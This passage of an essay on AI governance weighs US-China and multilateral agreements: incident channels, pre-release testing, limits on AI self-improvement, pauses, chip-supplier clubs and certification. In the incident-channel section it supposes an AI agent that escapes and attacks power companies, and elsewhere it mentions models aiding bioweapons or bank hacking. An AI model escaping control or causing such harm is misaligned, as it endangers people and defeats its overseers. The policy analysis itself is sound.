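The nuclear case is the closest match for how AI technology spreads. Khan carried designs out of a European company much as an engineer could carry training methods out of OpenAI. A suppliers' group for chips could slow outsiders down, since few companies make the most advanced ones. But it would face the same problem that France posed for nuclear suppliers, because members would fear losing customers to any important supplier that refused to join. Such a group would also have no control over published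 weights. A country with an internet connection and enough chips can run a recently released open model, without the thousands of precise parts that a centrifuge requires.

Trade penalties would have similar limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to get Beijing to agree to mutual pacing. The ozone treaty's trade ban worked differently, because members used it to enforce a limit they had already accepted, and most outsiders needed the members' markets more than the members needed theirs. China can threaten American trade in return. A ban would be more likely to work against a smaller outsider once Washington and Beijing had both accepted a limit. Payments would be harder to calculate than they were for CFCs, because accountants could estimate the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can say what a country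 loses by not building a frontier model.

Salib also writes that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Japan's experience supports this, since its 60 percent ratio gave opponents of the treaty a grievance that lasted until they won. Amodei's plan to slow American companies by no more than their lead, while keeping chip controls, would put Chinese officials in a similar position. The ozone agreement instead gave poorer countries more time. In AI, looser limits for the country that is behind would let it catch up, and many American senators would see that as a reason to reject the deal.

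Opponents of any AI agreement also cite the naval treaties. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns that the Washington treaty also began with talks, and that other nations could use limits on American firms to catch up. Hall's evidence partly supports the warning. Japan built up to its limits while the United States and Britain stayed well below theirs in cruisers and other smaller ships, and by the early 1930s Japan had more cruisers than the United States. But for most of that period, the United States built less than the treaty allowed because of tight budgets and hopes of further cuts.

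These cases cannot show that an AI agreement would succeed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists historical precedents for each of its articles, but its commentary acknowledges that they show only that similar measures are feasible. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), proposals for AI institutions often combine features of several existing bodies. This makes sense because no single case fits well, but a combination would still take time to negotiate. The nuclear suppliers took almost twenty years to close gaps they already knew about in the 1970s, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states can design rules.

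## Which limits need two players and which need all?

Limits on AI differ in how many parties they need, as earlier agreements did. Five naval powers could limit battleships because nobody else was building many, while the ozone agreement needed nearly every country that might make refrigerators to join. A promise about AI and nuclear launches is useful with only two states, but a ban on AI helping people make biological weapons fails if a single capable developer ignores it.

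| Limit | Who must comply | Companies to bind | Can one outsider undo it? | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The two governments | Frontier developers, which must report to their own government | No | Only if the incident comes out some other way |
| Human control of military decisions | Both countries' armed forces | Military contractors | No, for a war between the two | Hardly at all before a war |
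| Ban on narrow uses, such as biological weapons | Every country with a capable developer | Every developer of a capable model | Yes | Tests of public models, but secret state use stays hidden |
| Testing before release | Countries whose companies release advanced models | Those companies | In part | At once, if a model appears without a test |
| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | Countries with a frontier developer | About four companies today | Only once it reaches the frontier | Only from inside the company |
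| Full pause | Every country with enough chips | Developers, data centres and chipmakers | Yes, in time | Chip records, power use and whistleblowers |

### Where two players are enough

An incident channel needs little trust, because a warning usually helps the country that sends it. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese power companies, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was an accident, even if Beijing had kept quiet about its own last accident. But neither government can pass on what its companies have not told it, so each would have to make firms such as OpenAI or Moonshot report serious incidents within hours. A government would be most tempted to stay silent when a warning would reveal a secret project. According to ABC News, the two sides also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would give them a second way to reach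 each other. Other countries could join the incident channel later without weakening it, and France would also need a warning if the agent were running on French servers.

Military limits also start with two players. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no broader consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first. If both keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, a software error is less likely to start a war between them, whatever Russia does. Other countries matter more for limits on battlefield weapons, because an American commander who expects to face Russian drones that fire without human approval may not want to wait for approval either.

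A breach would be very hard to detect, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer weighs a computer's advice or approves it in two seconds. The two governments also could not easily extend the promise through other countries' AI laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence because AI laws often exempt it and governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead. When those rules are unpublished, an outsider cannot tell whether a country has any.

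### Where the number depends on who is at the frontier

Testing before release mainly requires the countries whose companies release advanced models to take part. Outsiders would notice at once if Moonshot published a model without a test certificate, and inspectors could check that the published weights were the ones they had tested. But Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so inspectors would need continuing access to check that the company had not switched versions.

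Testing can also spread without a treaty. If the United States and China allowed only tested models to be sold in their markets, Mistral would have to pass the tests to sell there. An untested model sold elsewhere would mostly harm its own users if it gave bad medical advice, but it could harm people anywhere if it helped criminals break into banks. Two countries could therefore get much of the benefit of testing for ordinary product safety, but less for cybersecurity. Their sales rules would give them no protection from models that companies use internally and never release.

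A speed limit on self-improvement would cover some of that internal use. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI makes the calculations on a company's chips more efficient, which Anthropic has relied on for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor without human involvement. His proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period would fall in between, because companies could keep using older models for research but not a significantly better new one.

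Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

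Moonshot is about three months behind, so Washington could impose the wait on its own companies and still expect to be ahead at the first milestone, but perhaps not at the second. The number of players a speed limit needs therefore depends on how long the delay is meant to be. A two-month delay might need only the American companies, while a two-year delay would also need Moonshot and probably others that are now further behind.

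### Where one outsider can undo the limit

Governments give up very little by banning AI help with biological weapons. In the two-player game, suppose cheating on such a ban is worth 3.2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. The lowest δ that sustains the deal falls from 0.5 to (3.2 − 3) / (3.2 − 1), or about 0.09, so even very impatient governments would keep it.

But the ban needs many members. Suppose ten developers stay outside it, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of releasing a model that helps somebody build a weapon. The chance that at least one does is 18 percent per year. It falls to 10 percent if five of the ten join and to 2 percent if nine do, so each new member makes everyone safer, but some risk remains until all ten have joined.

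The number of developers that have to join a biological weapons ban also grows each year, because the ban applies to everyone whose models have passed a fixed level of ability, and training keeps getting cheaper. A speed limit applies only to the developers in front, usually a few companies. Governments can reduce their reliance on AI developers by also regulating the companies that make DNA to order, because a terrorist with a recipe still needs materials.

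The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a narrow ban can be popular but weak. Nearly every country has joined it, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost twenty years after signing. Testers could check whether a public AI model refuses to help with a pathogen, but they would not have access to a model inside a military laboratory.

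A full pause on frontier development has to cover even more countries, though two could start one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer pause would require the rest of the world to join.

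The draft treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations) and require approval for runs of more than 10²². Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster is not much of a threat today.

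Better algorithms would change that. The draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the same sixteen chips could match today's forbidden run in under three months. A start-up with half a million dollars, rather than a country, might then be the outsider that undid the pause. The draft therefore also restricts research, which would mean monitoring the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Many democracies would find it harder to accept limits on what scientists may study than limits on chips.

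### Amodei's ranking and a dissent

ABC News reports that Amodei has ranked three possible agreements with rival states by feasibility. He thinks a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as producing biological weapons, is the most feasible. He considers an agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, more difficult, and a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement harder still.

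The order makes sense as a ranking of how much each government would have to give up, but not of how many players each agreement needs. Washington and Beijing could sign the ban most easily, but it needs the most other countries to make it work, so it could be hard to complete. The speed limit, third in the order, could be hard to agree on but fairly complete from the start, because it needs only a handful of companies.

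Amodei defends the speed limit by comparing it to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This argument is more convincing if both sides slow down together than if one cheats. If companies obeying the limit double their AI's research ability every three months and a cheater doubles it every two, the cheater is ahead by a factor of 1.26 after two months and a factor of four after a year. A few hidden missiles would rarely have mattered that much to a country with thousands of its own, so a speed limit needs quicker detection than the missile treaties did.

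Amodei's list leaves out a full pause, which he rejects. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

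Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, while Amodei hopes an extra year or two will be enough. The American lead over China is much shorter than Lifland's estimate, so a slowdown by one country cannot be enough.

The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues suggests that the United States does better to pause first if it thinks China is at least 48 percent likely to follow. This figure assumes that the two states are equally capable and that a loss of control is three times as bad as winning is good. Pausing first is less risky than the figure implies if the United States can resume after a few months, as Lifland proposes. But those months would use up much of the lead that makes American officials willing to talk, and arms control negotiations often take years.

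Anthropic's position has moved between these two. In June 2026 it urged a coordinated, verifiable pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Barnett and Scher suggest a step that people on both sides could support. Governments would build an "Off Switch" (the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to halt AI development on demand) before deciding whether to use it. Much of it would also be useful for a speed limit.

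### A two-state core that others can join

The draft treaty on superintelligence would start with two founding countries and add others over time. Members would get greater security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then possibly sanctions, and as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. This approach suits a long pause best, because two governments can begin one quickly but need other countries to complete it.

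Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has proposed a core agreement that treats outsiders very differently. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his Plan A, a verified US–China deal that would ban the fastest kinds of automated AI research and postpone superintelligence until around 2040. Frontier training centres would publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, while centres that serve customers could stay private. The plan would also let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability.

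Sharing progress in this way would give France or South Korea less reason to race for independence, but it would also teach every team that wanted to break the deal how to build the best models. Chip controls keep outsiders behind but make them resentful. A government that fears secret projects more than resentment would probably prefer the controls.

The founders are the players most likely to defect, because they are closest to the prize and each can be punished only by the other. The draft lists covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the main threats to the agreement. Outsiders would object that two governments had written the rules for everyone else, although the draft allows the governing council to expand.

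A core group of democracies would avoid some of the distrust. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, and Amodei's second step relies on such countries. But this group would not cover Moonshot, so a speed limit that lasted longer than the American lead would still need Beijing's agreement.

### A club of chip suppliers

A group of chip suppliers could restrain countries that refuse to join any treaty on AI itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls "a Non-Proliferation Treaty for state-of-the-art AI chips". Its members might sell advanced chips only to buyers that accept checks on how the chips are used.

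When a club enforces a limit by refusing to sell, the number of suppliers it needs depends on whether buyers have alternatives. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the most advanced lithography machines, so a refusal by the Netherlands alone could hold up most new factories for leading chips. Finished chips come from more sellers, and a Chinese company could supply any data centre that the club refused.

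China is therefore the most likely to defect if it stays outside the club, since Beijing already wants bigger markets for its chipmakers. Inside the club, the United States would face constant pressure from Nvidia to grant exceptions. Beijing would also have reason to see a club without China as another form of containment.

A supplier club could support a speed limit or a pause by keeping slower developers slow. But it would control new chips better than old ones. The draft superintelligence treaty requires governments to find the chips already in use, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if most are monitored. The club would do even less for a ban on biological weapons, because it cannot control published model weights.

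### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments supervise their own companies, and that an International AI Organization certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI meets international standards. Other countries could penalize uncertified jurisdictions by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include their AI. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names the international bodies for aviation and shipping as models.

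Certification deals with involuntary defection. If Moonshot released a model without testing it, inspectors would not have to find out whether Beijing had approved the release or failed to notice it. Chinese oversight would have fallen short either way, and China could lose its certificate. Aviation works similarly. In 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the regulator restored Mexico's rating in 2023. The airlines therefore had a reason to press their government for better oversight.

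The trade penalty is narrow. If South Korea lost its certificate, Hyundai could keep exporting cars by designing them with certified American AI, but Korean AI developers would lose Hyundai as a customer. That penalty is well aimed at commercial developers but would barely affect a state project that has no customers. Customs officers also cannot tell from a car which AI helped design it, so they would have to rely on company records.

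The player most likely to defect is a small country that keeps its certificate but supervises AI companies lightly to attract them. Shipping has had this problem for decades. Owners register ships in countries with lenient rules, and other countries have responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Countries could similarly test foreign AI models before allowing their sale, even models from certified countries.

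The largest countries are a more serious problem. Few governments could do without American or Chinese AI, so they would be reluctant to decertify either country. Certification therefore looks most useful for testing before release, where the penalty is losing a market and most third-country developers want to sell abroad. It could make outsiders follow rules that the two leaders had already accepted, but it could hardly force the leaders to accept them.

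No organisation of this kind seems to exist yet, although some of its components are on regulators' agendas. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' AI rules on subjects that include cross-border recognition of certificates, joint investigations, and market-access rules for foreign AI services. Such arrangements would let two regulators accept each other's tests. Trager and colleagues' plan goes further, because one body would judge all of a country's oversight and other governments would act on its verdict.

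### A universal treaty

The last design gives every country the same obligations from the start. It suits a biological weapons ban well, because such a ban requires little of most governments and becomes more effective with each new member. For a pause, it would close the gaps that a two-state deal leaves open, provided the treaty included inspections and members acted against states that refused to join.

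The country most likely to defect is one that sees little danger in AI and a large advantage in catching up. If the treaty cannot take effect without that country, the country can also veto it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still had not done so decades later.

Kerry and colleagues object more broadly that groups with more countries have less in common, so their agreements cover less, and that no single body can keep up with a technology that changes this fast. They prefer many overlapping coalitions, so that one coalition's failure does not stop the others. This is a good way to develop testing standards but less reassuring for a pause, because the next frontier model may appear in a gap in one coalition's coverage.

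Members would also have to decide what to do about a state that ignored them. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They doubt it would be stable, because each country would need to be able to monitor and damage its rivals' projects. They also rate the risk of war as high. Under a universal treaty, the targeted state would at least know the rules in advance and have had a chance to join.
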